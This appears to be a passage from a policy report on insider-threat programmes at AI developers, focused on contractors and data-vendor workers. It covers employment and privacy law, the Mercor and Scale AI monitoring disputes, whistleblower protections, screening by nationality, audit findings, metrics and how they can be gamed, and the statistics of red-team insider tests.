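The law may treat a worker as an employee even if the company calls them a contractor. In the 1990s Microsoft used freelancers who worked on the same teams as its staff, in some cases for years. The US tax authorities decided that many of them were employees, and a federal appeals court ruled that they could join the company's discounted share plan. In 2000 Microsoft agreed to pay about $97 million to settle the case.

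Most legal tests of employment depend heavily on how much control the company has over the work. California's test is stricter because the company must show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. The test has many exceptions, but a freelancer who maintains an AI developer's training code could easily fail the second condition, however loosely the developer supervised them.

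Where control is the main issue in deciding whether a developer employs a vendor's workers, security rules are probably the least risky kind of rule for it to impose. A developer that requires individual logins and a managed laptop is protecting its own property. If it also sets the hours, decides the pay and disciplines people for slow work, it is behaving like an employer. Courts weigh all the circumstances, so a developer can't be sure where the line is. The safest arrangement is for the developer to control its own systems and for the vendor to manage the workers. For example, the developer can close someone's account, while the vendor decides whether to dismiss them.

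If workers can reach the model weights or training code, a developer shouldn't supervise them less closely just to avoid becoming their employer. The invented company from the earlier sections has 150 contractors in its two most sensitive tiers and could afford to hire those it needs to direct every day.

### Background checks and shared files in the United States

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that buys a background report from a screening firm must first tell the person in a separate document and get written permission. If it plans to reject the person because of the report, it must first give them a copy so that they can correct mistakes. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission have read these rules as covering contractors, but some courts have limited them to employees. A company can avoid the question by following the same steps for everyone.

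The Act complicates the advice that a developer inspect a sample of its vendor's screening files. The worker may have given permission only to the vendor, and a vendor that regularly passes background reports to other companies may take on the legal duties of a screening firm. One lawsuit claims that Mercor broke federal rules by sharing background checks with partners, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The permission form should therefore name the developer, or the screening firm can confirm which checks it did without sending the findings.

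Software that rates applicants may also fall under the Act. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) describes a pending case against Eightfold, whose product predicts whether applicants would suit a job and labels them, for example as a "team player". The plaintiffs say Eightfold compiled their data without the required disclosures or consent. If they win, a vendor that buys automated trust scores for its workers could face similar claims.

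State laws add further limits. Since 18 April 2026, most employers in New York may not use credit history in employment decisions, though the law firm Fisher Phillips notes exceptions. Government clearances look closely at people's finances, so a private version would have to fit one of these exceptions.

### Monitoring under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than it needs and to tell people how it uses their data. A worker's consent is usually a weak basis, because someone who would lose their job by refusing isn't free to refuse. Companies more often rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the worker's interests. Companies may check criminal records only where EU or national law allows it, so a developer can't simply impose one worldwide screening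 standard on its vendors.

These rules allow many security measures. A developer can easily justify recording which account opened an unreleased model and when, but would find it harder to justify recording every keystroke of a rater who sees only released models. It is also easier to justify asking a vendor a few agreed questions about a suspicious account than requesting the whole personnel file, provided workers know the vendor may answer such questions.

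The EU's 2024 directive on platform work covers companies that use automated systems to organise people's paid work through an app or website. It applies wherever the company is based, as long as the work takes place in the EU. Many data-labelling platforms probably qualify. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

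The directive's limits on automated monitoring also protect self-employed workers. A platform may not process workers' private conversations, or collect data about them while they are neither working nor offering to work. It may compare a worker's face with an earlier photograph of them, but may not search a database of faces to identify someone. A human must make any decision to suspend an account, and the platform must give written reasons. A system could probably still block a single suspicious download automatically, but it couldn't lock a freelancer out of work without a human decision.

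Regulators may soon have to decide how closely a data vendor can monitor its workers. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries against Scale AI over Outlier, a platform with more than 900,000 freelancers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, says the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris collective, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole work session. noyb also objects to face and identity checks that Outlier allegedly repeated without explanation.

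Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports this response and adds that regulators have not established any wrongdoing. The response addresses the charge of secrecy better than the charge of excessive monitoring, since the GDPR can forbid monitoring that a company has fully disclosed.

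Repeated identity checks have a legitimate purpose, because people buy and sell Outlier accounts. A platform can tell workers at the start that it will make unannounced checks, why it makes them and how long it keeps the recordings, without revealing when the checks will happen.

### The lawsuits by Mercor's workers

Mercor's workers began suing almost as soon as news of its breach came out. Lisa Gill filed a class action in California on 1 April 2026, according to Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. HR Dive counted at least four cases that month in the same federal court, all brought by independent contractors. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reported at least seven cases by 22 April.

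Some of the claims concern the breach itself. SC Media reported that the plaintiffs accuse Mercor of negligence, breach of an implied contract and unfair competition, and want compensation for the cost of dealing with identity theft. According to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing the company, Mercor held recorded interviews, facial biometric data, background-check files, tax and bank details, and screenshots of workers' own computers. A monitoring program called Insightful allegedly took the screenshots.

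The plaintiffs also make claims that do not depend on the break-in. They say that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it used recorded job interviews to train AI models, according to PYMNTS. An AI developer might well want its vendors to share monitoring data to catch insiders, so a ruling on the monitoring claim could affect many programmes.

Mercor has confirmed the breach, but the extent of the theft and the legality of its monitoring are still in dispute. The reports of the lawsuits describe allegations, not rulings. Many of the claims may never get a public ruling. Mercor's worker agreement requires arbitration, which is normally private, according to ClaimsHero, a company that is signing up workers to bring such claims.

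An earlier dispute over video interviews gives some idea of the possible cost. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces. HireVue, which sells interview software, settled a class action under that law for $3.75 million, an estimated $150 per claimant, according to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026). The settlement doesn't establish that HireVue or Mercor broke the law.

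### Monitoring records as a target

Software that takes screenshots to detect theft makes another copy of whatever is on the screen. On a data worker's computer, this may include a client's confidential instructions and, if the worker owns the computer, their bank balance. An attacker who gets into the stored screenshots could see material from several clients' projects at once.

The number of stored screenshots depends mostly on the retention period. Suppose a vendor takes a screenshot every ten minutes from 17,500 people who each work four hours a day. That makes 420,000 images a day, or 105 million in a year of 250 working days. If the vendor deletes each image after 20 working days, an attacker can take at most 8.4 million.

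Early deletion can also destroy evidence. Google discovered most of Linwei Ding's uploads by searching old network records. A sensible compromise is to keep plain access logs for a year or more but delete screenshots within weeks, unless they belong to an open case. The logs record which account opened which file, but not what the file contained. The company should protect screenshots as carefully as the material they show.

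Face recordings need particular care because people can't change their faces after a theft the way they can change a password. For most workers, the company could record that they passed an identity check and delete the video. It has a better reason to keep an interview photograph for later comparison if the person works in a sensitive tier.

### Who the whistleblower laws protect

People who work with a model may find out that its developer has hidden a bad test result or ignored a serious security flaw. How well they are protected if they report it depends on where they are and who pays them.

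| Law | The developer's employees | Its independent contractors | Staff of its vendors and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, though only some can report dangers that break no law | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No protection of its own | No protection of its own | No protection of its own |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Yes | Yes | Only against their own employer |
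| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Yes | Yes | Only against the firm that pays them |
| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

California's SB 53 gives the strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger arising from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the investigation. Other employees can report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law.

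Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors and board members, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of contractors among changes made "to address opposition concerns". This was a poor concession because AI companies often use contractors to test the safety of their models, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out. LawAI thinks a long-term, full-time contractor for one company might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but few people would want to risk their income on that argument by making a report.

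New York dropped whistleblower protection from its AI law. An earlier version of the RAISE Act barred large developers from retaliating against employees, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Whistleblower Network News. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no section on whistleblowers, though it leaves rights under other laws intact. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It covers independent contractors and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Contractors are therefore better protected in New York than in California.

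The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a member of Congress or a supervisor. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. The bill would also cover reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. A contractor who reported a flaw in the insider-threat programme, such as a vendor's raters sharing one password, might therefore be protected.

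The bill has made little progress. The U.S. Senate referred it to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions on 15 May 2025, and it was still there in June 2026 (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*). That month its sponsors proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). The original bill already covered contractors, although they credit the amendment with adding them. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

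Even if it passed, the bill would not protect many vendor workers against the AI developer they report, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the worker for work. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, point out that a researcher employed by an evaluator would have no protection against a developer they reported. They propose covering anyone who gets access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Congress has already extended some protections to the staff of federal contractors, and in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that a law on shareholder fraud protects the employees of a public company's contractors.

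A developer doesn't employ a vendor's workers, but it could punish one by telling the vendor to take them off the project. Workers at federal contractors face the same risk from the government. On 21 May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect them when a federal employee orders the reprisal, according to congress.wiki (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reported that a bipartisan bill on contractor whistleblowers was postponed on 30 November after a quorum objection.

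The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive avoids much of this problem because it covers people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of that Act. In the United States, a 2016 trade-secrets law already allows anyone, including contractors, to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. This doesn't help someone who wants to report a danger that is still legal.

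### Keeping reports apart from leak investigations

Companies can protect more people than the law requires, but their promises have mostly concerned employees. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 let its staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. It also promised that agreements with employees, job candidates and former employees would not stop them from raising safety concerns, but it made no such promise to vendors' workers.

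A developer should open its reporting channel to everyone who has or used to have access. Its contracts with vendors should allow their workers to use the channel without telling the vendor first.

The security team may mistake a whistleblower for a thief. Both may open files outside their normal work, save copies and contact outsiders. A whistleblower whose warnings go unanswered may also sound like a disgruntled employee. The executive order that created the US government's insider-threat programmes therefore barred them from trying to deter or detect lawful whistleblowing by employees or contractors. A company can adopt the same rule and support it with procedures.

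An office outside the security team, such as a board committee with its own lawyer, should receive whistleblowers' reports and store them where the security team can't read them. Whistleblowers can tell this office where the relevant documents are, so that it can preserve them and the whistleblowers don't need to make copies. Monitoring software shouldn't search for messages to regulators or lawyers.

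Before investigators question a suspect about a leak, the reporting office should check whether that person has made a protected report. Delaying only those cases would reveal who had made a report, so the office should review every leak case and take the same number of days over each. If the suspect has made a report, any penalty should need approval from someone independent. A report doesn't excuse an unrelated theft, so a person who copied model weights for a competitor would still face a penalty.

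The developer's right to remove a vendor's worker without proving misconduct needs a similar safeguard. The developer can still close the worker's account immediately in an emergency, but the reporting office should review the removal afterwards. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. A developer could voluntarily apply that rule to removals.

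Workers may stay silent even with these safeguards, because they can see that the company monitors them but can't see how it keeps the reports separate. Silent workers are hard to count, so a low number of reports isn't evidence that all is well. The company can help by telling workers how to reach a regulator from their own phones, outside any system it monitors.

### Screening by nationality or family ties

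The security argument for considering nationality is serious, because some governments recruit insiders among their citizens abroad or threaten their relatives back home. Chinese law, for example, requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

Nationality is a poor way to identify a spy. About one in 100,000 Americans with security clearances has been convicted of spying. Even if people with close family in a particular country were ten times as likely to spy, or one in 10,000, a company that rejected all of them would turn away 9,999 harmless people for each spy. The foreign government could also recruit somebody else. North Korean IT workers already get around such a rule by using Americans' identities.

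US law bars employers from discriminating by national origin and, in many cases, by citizenship. A separate civil-rights law bans discrimination by race or ancestry in contracts, which also protects independent contractors. Exceptions apply where a law or government contract requires citizenship, and some technology needs an export licence before a foreign national can see it. Companies can easily apply these rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the Justice Department's claim that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens.

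The US Justice Department's experience with its China Initiative is discouraging. The department started the programme in 2018 to fight economic espionage, and went on to prosecute many academics for failing to disclose links to China. *The US Crackdown on Chinese Economic Espionage Is a Mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, MIT Technology Review, 2021) identified 77 cases. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some defendants live in China and will probably never stand trial. But several prosecutions of academics in the United States also failed, including one against the MIT engineer Gang Chen. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. It said it had found no evidence of bias, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

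A developer can ask everyone in a sensitive tier, regardless of nationality, whether a foreign government or a competitor pays them and whether anyone has put pressure on them or their family. It should promise that they won't automatically lose the job over an honest answer. A worker whose parents have been threatened is much safer if they can ask the company for help than if they keep the threats secret.

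### Does fair treatment reduce harm?

Insider risk depends partly on how a company treats people after giving them access. For *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University surveyed organisations about their workplaces and their insider incidents. Organisations whose workers seemed to feel better supported tended to have less misconduct. The survey was small, and it can't show which caused which, since an organisation may start treating its staff with more suspicion after a theft.

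*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990) provides stronger evidence about cause. A manufacturer cut pay by 15 percent for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, a senior manager explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while workers at the other got a brief announcement. Theft rose at both plants, but much more at the one with the brief announcement, and fell again when normal pay returned. There was no such rise at a third plant, where pay was not cut. With only three plants, other differences between them could have affected the result, and stealing tools is very different from selling a model to a foreign state.

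The findings still matter for vendor work, where pay can fall or a project can end without notice. The cheapest improvements are to pay people on time, explain changes before they happen and let workers appeal suspensions. A developer can require these in its vendor contracts and check compliance by asking a sample of workers as well as the vendor.

Raising pay costs more. If the invented company's 17,500 lowest-tier workers average 1,000 hours a year, an extra dollar an hour would cost $17.5 million, as much as buying each of them a laptop. The company would also have to make sure the vendor passed the money on. An extra $1,000 a year might prevent some petty theft and resentment, but it wouldn't outbid a criminal offering $10,000 for a password, and it wouldn't deter an impostor, who would receive the raise too.

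## How can a company test whether its programme works?

A company can test whether its insider-threat programme exists on paper, whether it operates, and whether it reduces harm. A written policy and an organisation chart show that the programme exists on paper. To show that it operates, the company needs evidence such as accounts that were closed on time and reports that reached somebody who acted on them. Whether it reduces harm is much harder to assess, because the company would have to know how much damage insiders would have done without it. Most assessments check the paperwork and some of the operation, but don't try to measure harm.

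### What the self-assessment tools score

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Maturity Framework* (2018) is a guide for federal agencies that want to go beyond the government's minimum standards. It describes 19 features of an advanced programme, including measures of progress, independent checks on the programme's own staff, and regular exercises. It has no scoring scale, so an agency can list the features it has but can't grade itself. Each agency also chooses its own measures of progress.

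The framework doesn't mention contractors, although it advises agencies to train their whole workforce and not just people with security clearances. It also recommends agreements for sharing concerns about individuals, but only between government programmes. An AI developer could make similar agreements with its data vendors.

CISA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Program Evaluation Tool* (2024) introduces a questionnaire that the agency developed with Carnegie Mellon University, especially for small and medium-sized organisations without their own security departments. According to CISA's *Insider Risk Management Program Evaluation (IRMPE) Self-Assessment User Guide* (2021), it takes about four hours, and a well-informed person can complete it alone. It has 67 questions about specific practices in three areas: programme management, personnel and training, and data collection and analysis. Another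 39 questions ask how well established the practices are. The company answers "yes", "incomplete" or "no" and gets a level from 0 to 5 in each area.

The scoring is strict, since following one practice only partly keeps a company at level 0 for the whole area. But the questions about effectiveness don't come until level 4, so a company can reach level 3, with a policy, a budget and qualified staff, without ever measuring its results.

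Many of the questions in CISA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Program Evaluation (IRMPE)* (2021) are about documents. A company can answer "yes" to having the ability to detect, investigate and respond to incidents if it has documented that ability. Other questions concern operation, such as whether the company tracks each incident until somebody resolves it. One measure suggested for level 4 is the percentage of programme activities that have been assessed in some way, which has little to do with harm. Another, the number of incidents that exposed gaps in detection, is more useful but leaves out any incident that nobody noticed.

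The questionnaire covers contractors unevenly. It includes contractors and vendors in awareness training, and it asks whether the company has identified the third parties that provide critical services. But another question asks only whether the programme's founding document defines who is covered, and it gives "only the organization's employees" as an example of a definition. A company that excluded every contractor could therefore answer "yes" to that question if the document stated the exclusion.

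A developer would learn more by completing the questionnaire twice, once for its employees and once for its vendors' workers. Any question answered differently for the two groups points to a gap. The people who run the programme shouldn't be the only ones answering, because they would be assessing their own work. Internal auditors could ask for the evidence behind each "yes". The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's own association, thinks its members are well placed to do this, and its *Auditing Insider Threat Programs* (2026) provides tools for such audits.

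### What government auditors found

Auditors have examined US government programmes for more than a decade and often found that an agency had a programme but wasn't fully running it. MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, reported that only about half a dozen agencies met a December 2016 deadline for full operation, although 86 percent of respondents to its survey had some kind of formal programme. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that parts of the Defense Department were applying the minimum standards inconsistently, according to Defense One's *DOD coming up short on insider threat safeguards, GAO says* (2015).

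The most relevant audit for an AI developer concerns the Department of Energy, which relies on contractors to run its nuclear weapons sites. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), the department had over 13,000 federal employees, and its contractors employed over 120,000 people. More than eight years after setting up its insider-threat programme, the department still did not meet seven of the 26 minimum standards. It couldn't confirm that all its cleared workers had completed their training, partly because many contractors kept their own records.

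The department had told its contractors to support the programme, but not what information to share, when, or with whom. One of the eight weapons sites didn't have the department's insider-threat order in its contract. The head of the insider-threat group at one site told GAO that the group reported nothing directly to the department's central analysis office. The department's inspector general found that contractors withheld information because they were afraid of losing the contract. An AI company's data vendors have the same reason to withhold information.

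Outside reviewers had given the department about 50 findings and recommendations since 2015, but nobody there formally tracked what happened to them. Officials tracked the programme's own plan until 2019, when they had completed 10 of its 55 tasks. Some officials apparently objected to more documentation, telling reviewers from NASA that it could lead to more accountability.

In December 2024 the department issued a new order, and by spring 2026 GAO had closed five of its seven recommendations. It closed the one about contractors' duties because the order now sets out those duties in detail, but GAO gives no figures on whether the sites now report more.

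Reports may never arrive, even when the rules require them. The Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) covered 200 incidents that five parts of the department should have reported to a central office. The office never received reports on 85 of them. The other reports took between one day and more than two years to arrive. The department had set no deadlines, and nobody regularly checked whether reports were missing.

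A programme can also meet its formal requirements and still miss what matters most. The Federal Reserve Board OIG's *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (2026) found that the US central bank had a fully accredited programme for classified information. But discussions about interest rates are generally not classified, even though they can move markets. Three separate programmes covered unclassified information, and the one responsible for interest-rate discussions had staff time equal to about a third of one full-time employee. One of the bank's employees, now retired, began sharing sensitive information with Chinese intelligence in 2017.

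The Federal Reserve Board also had no agreed list of its most important assets. Its Office of Inspector General had recommended a strategy for sensitive unclassified information in 2016, but the recommendation was still open ten years later. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it left its human feedback platforms out of its first risk report.

Different teams may also fail to work together. An inspector general found that management decisions at the Transportation Security Administration caused friction between its investigators and its insider-threat section, according to Bloomberg Government's *TSA Faulted for Fumbling Coordination on Insider Threat Risks* (2025). At an AI developer, the purchasing department and the security team could easily clash over a vendor.

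These audits mainly check agencies against standards and recommended practices. They are good evidence of whether programmes operate, but much weaker evidence of how much harm the programmes prevent.

### Four measures and how people can game them

A company needs a few figures it can calculate every quarter. The number of security violations is a poor choice because it is hard to interpret. According to the US Government Accountability Office, US inspectors carried out over 4,600 security reviews of contractors cleared to hold government secrets in the 2025 fiscal year and documented 815 violations. If that number fell the next year, security might have improved, but contractors might also have reported less or inspectors might have missed more.

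Four other measures would tell an AI developer more about how it handles people it doesn't employ.

| Measure | Definition | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of non-employee accounts with a named owner | Accounts with one named user whom the supplier has confirmed in the past 90 days, divided by all non-employee accounts that work on a randomly chosen day. An automated account needs one named person responsible for it. | Name a supervisor as the owner of a whole team's accounts, or leave accounts out of the total |
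| Time to remove access | Time from the end of a person's work until their last account, key or badge stops working. The company reports the median and the worst case, and counts access that is still open. | Start the clock when the supplier reports the departure, or leave out open cases |
| Share of vendors whose screening the developer has checked | Vendors for which the developer inspected a random sample of screening files, or got confirmation from the screening firm, in the past 12 months, divided by all vendors and subcontractors whose workers have access | Check only the easiest vendors, or let them choose the files |
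| Time from signal to decision | Time from the first record of a warning sign, at the developer or the vendor, until an authorised person records a decision. The company reports the median, the worst case and the number still undecided. | Open cases late, or close difficult ones quickly as harmless |

The invented company from the earlier sections has 20,800 contractors and vendor workers. If each has one account and 96 percent of the accounts have a named owner, 832 accounts have no named owner. The company should take the total number of accounts from its login system, because a list kept by hand will leave out forgotten accounts. It can also phone a random sample of owners and ask what they last used the account for, which will be hard to answer for a supervisor who is listed as the owner of twelve accounts.

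A short median time to close leavers' accounts can hide long delays. Suppose 100 vendor workers leave, and the vendor immediately reports 95 of them but forgets the other five. The 95 accounts close within an hour, while the five stay open for weeks until they expire. The median is still under an hour. If the company measures the time from the vendor's report, the five forgotten accounts don't appear in the figures at all.

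The share of vendors checked can be a misleading measure of coverage because vendors differ so much in size. If nine vendors have 100 workers each and a tenth has 17,000, a company that checks the nine small ones has covered 90 percent of its vendors but only 5 percent of their workers. Companies should therefore also report the share of vendor workers covered, separately for each access tier.

Any measure of the time from signal to decision has to count signals that never reach the developer. In the Defense Department audit, a median based on the 115 reports that arrived would have left out the 85 that did not. An auditor can find missing reports by going through the vendor's own incident records and checking whether a report of each incident reached the developer. To discourage people from closing cases too quickly, someone outside the team should re-examine a random sample of closed cases.

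The company should calculate these figures separately for employees, contractors and vendor workers, because good results for employees can hide bad ones for the other two groups. It also shouldn't base managers' bonuses on the figures, since that would give managers a reason to manipulate them in the ways listed in the table.

### Live tests with a contractor's access

A company can use its records to see how its programme handles ordinary events. To test how the programme handles an attack, the company can ask a red team (a group authorised to imitate an attacker) to act like a harmful insider.

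At RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), testers start with an employee's credentials. A test that starts with a vendor worker's credentials is different, because the tester may be working from home on a personal computer, with no colleagues nearby and less access than an employee. They probably won't reach the model weights, but they may be able to use a model without permission or add bad training examples. Any investigation will also test how well the vendor answers the developer's questions.

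The vendor should create the tester's account as it would for a new rater. The tester can then try to open other people's tasks, find unreleased models, get a key for sending automated requests, or sign in after their assignment has ended. Such a test might have exposed the flaw that let vendor workers use Mythos Preview. Testers in other roles are also useful. For example, a tester with a cleaner's badge could leave a dummy recording device in a meeting room to see how long it takes anyone to find it.

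The company should record whether it blocked each attempt and, separately, whether anyone noticed it. If a system blocks a tester but nobody looks into the attempt, a real insider could keep trying other routes. After the software raises an alarm, the test should continue until someone has contacted the vendor, received an answer and decided what to do.

Testers need written permission from the developer, the vendor and any cloud provider whose systems they will enter. Their targets should be harmless, such as a fake weights file or specially marked tasks. They must not access data belonging to the vendor's other clients. A few senior people should know about the test so that they can stop it if something goes wrong.

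A company can stage a report to test whether warnings reach its insider-threat team. For example, a volunteer at a vendor could report a made-up offer of a bribe. The company then measures how long the report takes to reach the team and checks whether the volunteer's supervisor found out who sent it. The company can also send an invented safety concern to the separate whistleblower office and check that the security team can't see it. The head of that office should know about the test so that real reports don't wait behind a fake one.

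The National Insider Threat Task Force recommends regular exercises to practise inquiries and responses, and to test privacy safeguards and the thresholds for raising an alarm. A developer can run these jointly with a vendor. For example, the two companies could discuss what they would do if the vendor learned on a Friday evening that a stranger had paid two of its raters for screenshots. They would have to decide who closes the accounts, who saves the records, who talks to the raters and whether to warn the vendor's other clients. Such a discussion takes a few hours and may reveal basic problems, such as an emergency number that nobody answers.

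People may not do in practice what they say they would do in a discussion, so a developer and its vendor can follow the discussion with a live drill. The vendor ends a volunteer's assignment without warning the developer's security team, and the developer measures how long the volunteer's access lasts.

### Consent and harm to the people tested

Tests can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. A vendor might stop using a freelancer who clicked on a fake phishing email, or a supervisor might keep distrusting someone who was only playing a part in a test. Freelancers are particularly vulnerable because they can lose their work without a formal dismissal or an appeal.

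The developer and its vendors should tell all workers in advance that tests take place, what kinds to expect and what will happen to the results. They needn't announce the dates. This warning makes the tests slightly less realistic, but it may deter some real misconduct. In some countries, companies may also have to consult workers' representatives first.

Anyone who plays a suspect in a test should volunteer and be paid for their time. Testers shouldn't use a real worker's account without that worker's agreement, and they shouldn't plant evidence that points to a colleague. If the test leads the company to suspend somebody else by mistake, the company should immediately restore that person's access, make up any lost pay and explain the mistake to their employer.

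Companies should not punish people for failing a test. If 30 raters out of 400 enter their passwords on a fake login page, the developer has learned that it needs hardware keys or better training. If the vendor fires those 30, the other raters learn to hide their mistakes, including mistakes that involve real attackers. The contract should therefore forbid vendors from using the results to discipline individuals, except when a test uncovers real misconduct.

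Offering workers fake bribes is the hardest kind of test to justify. The EU's code of practice calls for periodic tests of personnel integrity, and some companies may read that as permission to offer workers money. But the offer may tempt someone in financial trouble who would never have set out to sell company secrets. A company can learn much of what it needs by explaining the exercise to volunteers and checking whether they know how to report an offer, whether the reporting channel works and how quickly someone responds.

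### How much can 20 tests prove?

Suppose a company stages 20 thefts and detects all of them. The true detection rate could still be well below 100 percent. If the programme detected only 86 percent of such thefts, it would get a perfect score about 5 percent of the time, because 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times is about 0.05. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, the true rate could therefore be as low as 86 percent. More generally, for a perfect score:

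lowest plausible detection rate = 0.05^(1 ÷ number of tests)

A company would need to run 59 tests without a miss to show that it detects at least 95 percent of insider thefts, and 299 to show that it detects at least 99 percent. Few companies could run that many realistic tests in a year.

If the company detects 15 of the 20, the true detection rate is roughly between 51 and 91 percent. This range allows for error in both directions, whereas the 86 percent figure is only a lower limit. The two-sided range for a perfect score would be 83 to 100 percent.

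Small improvements are hard to distinguish from luck. If the company detects 15 of 20 thefts this year and 18 of 20 next year, the programme may have improved, but luck would produce an improvement at least that large about one time in five if the programme had not changed.

An overall score can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers use employees' accounts in 15 tests and vendor workers' accounts in five, and the company detects only the 15 that used employees' accounts. Its overall score is 75 percent, but its true detection rate for vendor workers is probably below 45 percent. A company that wants to know how well it detects vendor workers has to run enough tests with their accounts.

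A year without a detected incident is even weaker evidence. Suppose the company detects half of all harmful acts, and these happen independently at a steady average rate. At 95 percent confidence, its record is compatible with an average of up to six harmful acts a year:

highest plausible average per year = 3 ÷ detection rate

The 3 is used because a company that detects an average of three incidents a year will still detect none in about 5 percent of years. Six is a limit on the long-run average. If five incidents happened in one particular year, the company would have only about a 3 percent chance of missing them all.

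The limit rises quickly as detection gets worse, and the group the company knows least about will often have the fewest detected incidents. If the company notices half of the harmful acts by employees but only an eighth of those by vendor workers, a year with no detected incidents in either group is compatible with an average of up to six acts by employees and 24 by vendor workers.

### Why real insiders may be harder to catch

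The calculations above depend on the staged thefts resembling real ones. But testers usually have a few weeks, so they may copy files quickly, while a real insider can take a little each month. Testers also tend to use methods they already know and can try safely. The security team may have heard that a test is coming and so pay closer attention than usual.

The mix of theft methods a company tests can greatly affect the detection rate it measures. Suppose a programme detects 95 percent of large downloads but only 20 percent of thefts by phone camera. If 18 of 20 tests involve downloads and the other two involve cameras, the company should expect to detect about 88 percent of the test thefts. If real thefts are split evenly between the two methods, it will detect only about 58 percent of them. Running more tests with the same mix would make the company more confident in the wrong number.

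Tests can also make a programme look weaker than it is. A professional tester may be more skilful than a bored rater, and colleagues may notice a real insider's grievances or sudden spending, which a tester can't easily imitate. The second reason applies less to freelancers who work alone.

A company can make its tests more realistic by using methods from real cases, including methods that its software handles badly. Some tests should last for months. People outside the security team should choose the dates and methods, and the team shouldn't get credit for an alarm if somebody had warned it about the test.

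### Measuring whether harm has fallen

Even a large company has too few serious incidents to measure directly whether its programme reduces harm. Suppose it gives 10,000 vendor workers extra protection and leaves another 10,000 as they are. If one worker in 1,000 would normally do something harmful each year, and the protection halves that rate, the company can expect about five incidents a year in the protected group and ten in the other. Even if it detected all 15, a split at least that favourable to the protected group would occur by chance about 15 percent of the time if the protection had no effect. If the company missed half of the incidents, the comparison would be even less conclusive.

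A company can more easily measure how much a tester takes before somebody stops them. If a tester copies 1 GB a day and the company takes ten days to respond, it loses 10 GB. If it then limits each account to 0.1 GB a day, the same tester gets only 1 GB, even though the response still takes ten days. For training data, the equivalent measure is the number of bad examples that reach a model before someone removes them.

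The company can also study problems that are common enough to count, such as shared passwords and unreported departures. If it has ten vendors, it could randomly choose five to start sending a daily list of departures, then compare how long former workers' accounts stay open in the two groups. With so few vendors, one badly run firm could distort the result. After six months, the company can introduce the daily list at the other five and see whether accounts there also close sooner.

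## How can regulators and the public check a programme they cannot see?

A developer has good reasons to keep most details of its insider-threat programme secret. If it published the download size that triggers an alarm, a thief could avoid detection by copying slightly less each day. But if it publishes nothing, regulators, customers and the public have only its word that the programme works, or that it covers anyone beyond its own staff.

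### What does secrecy protect?

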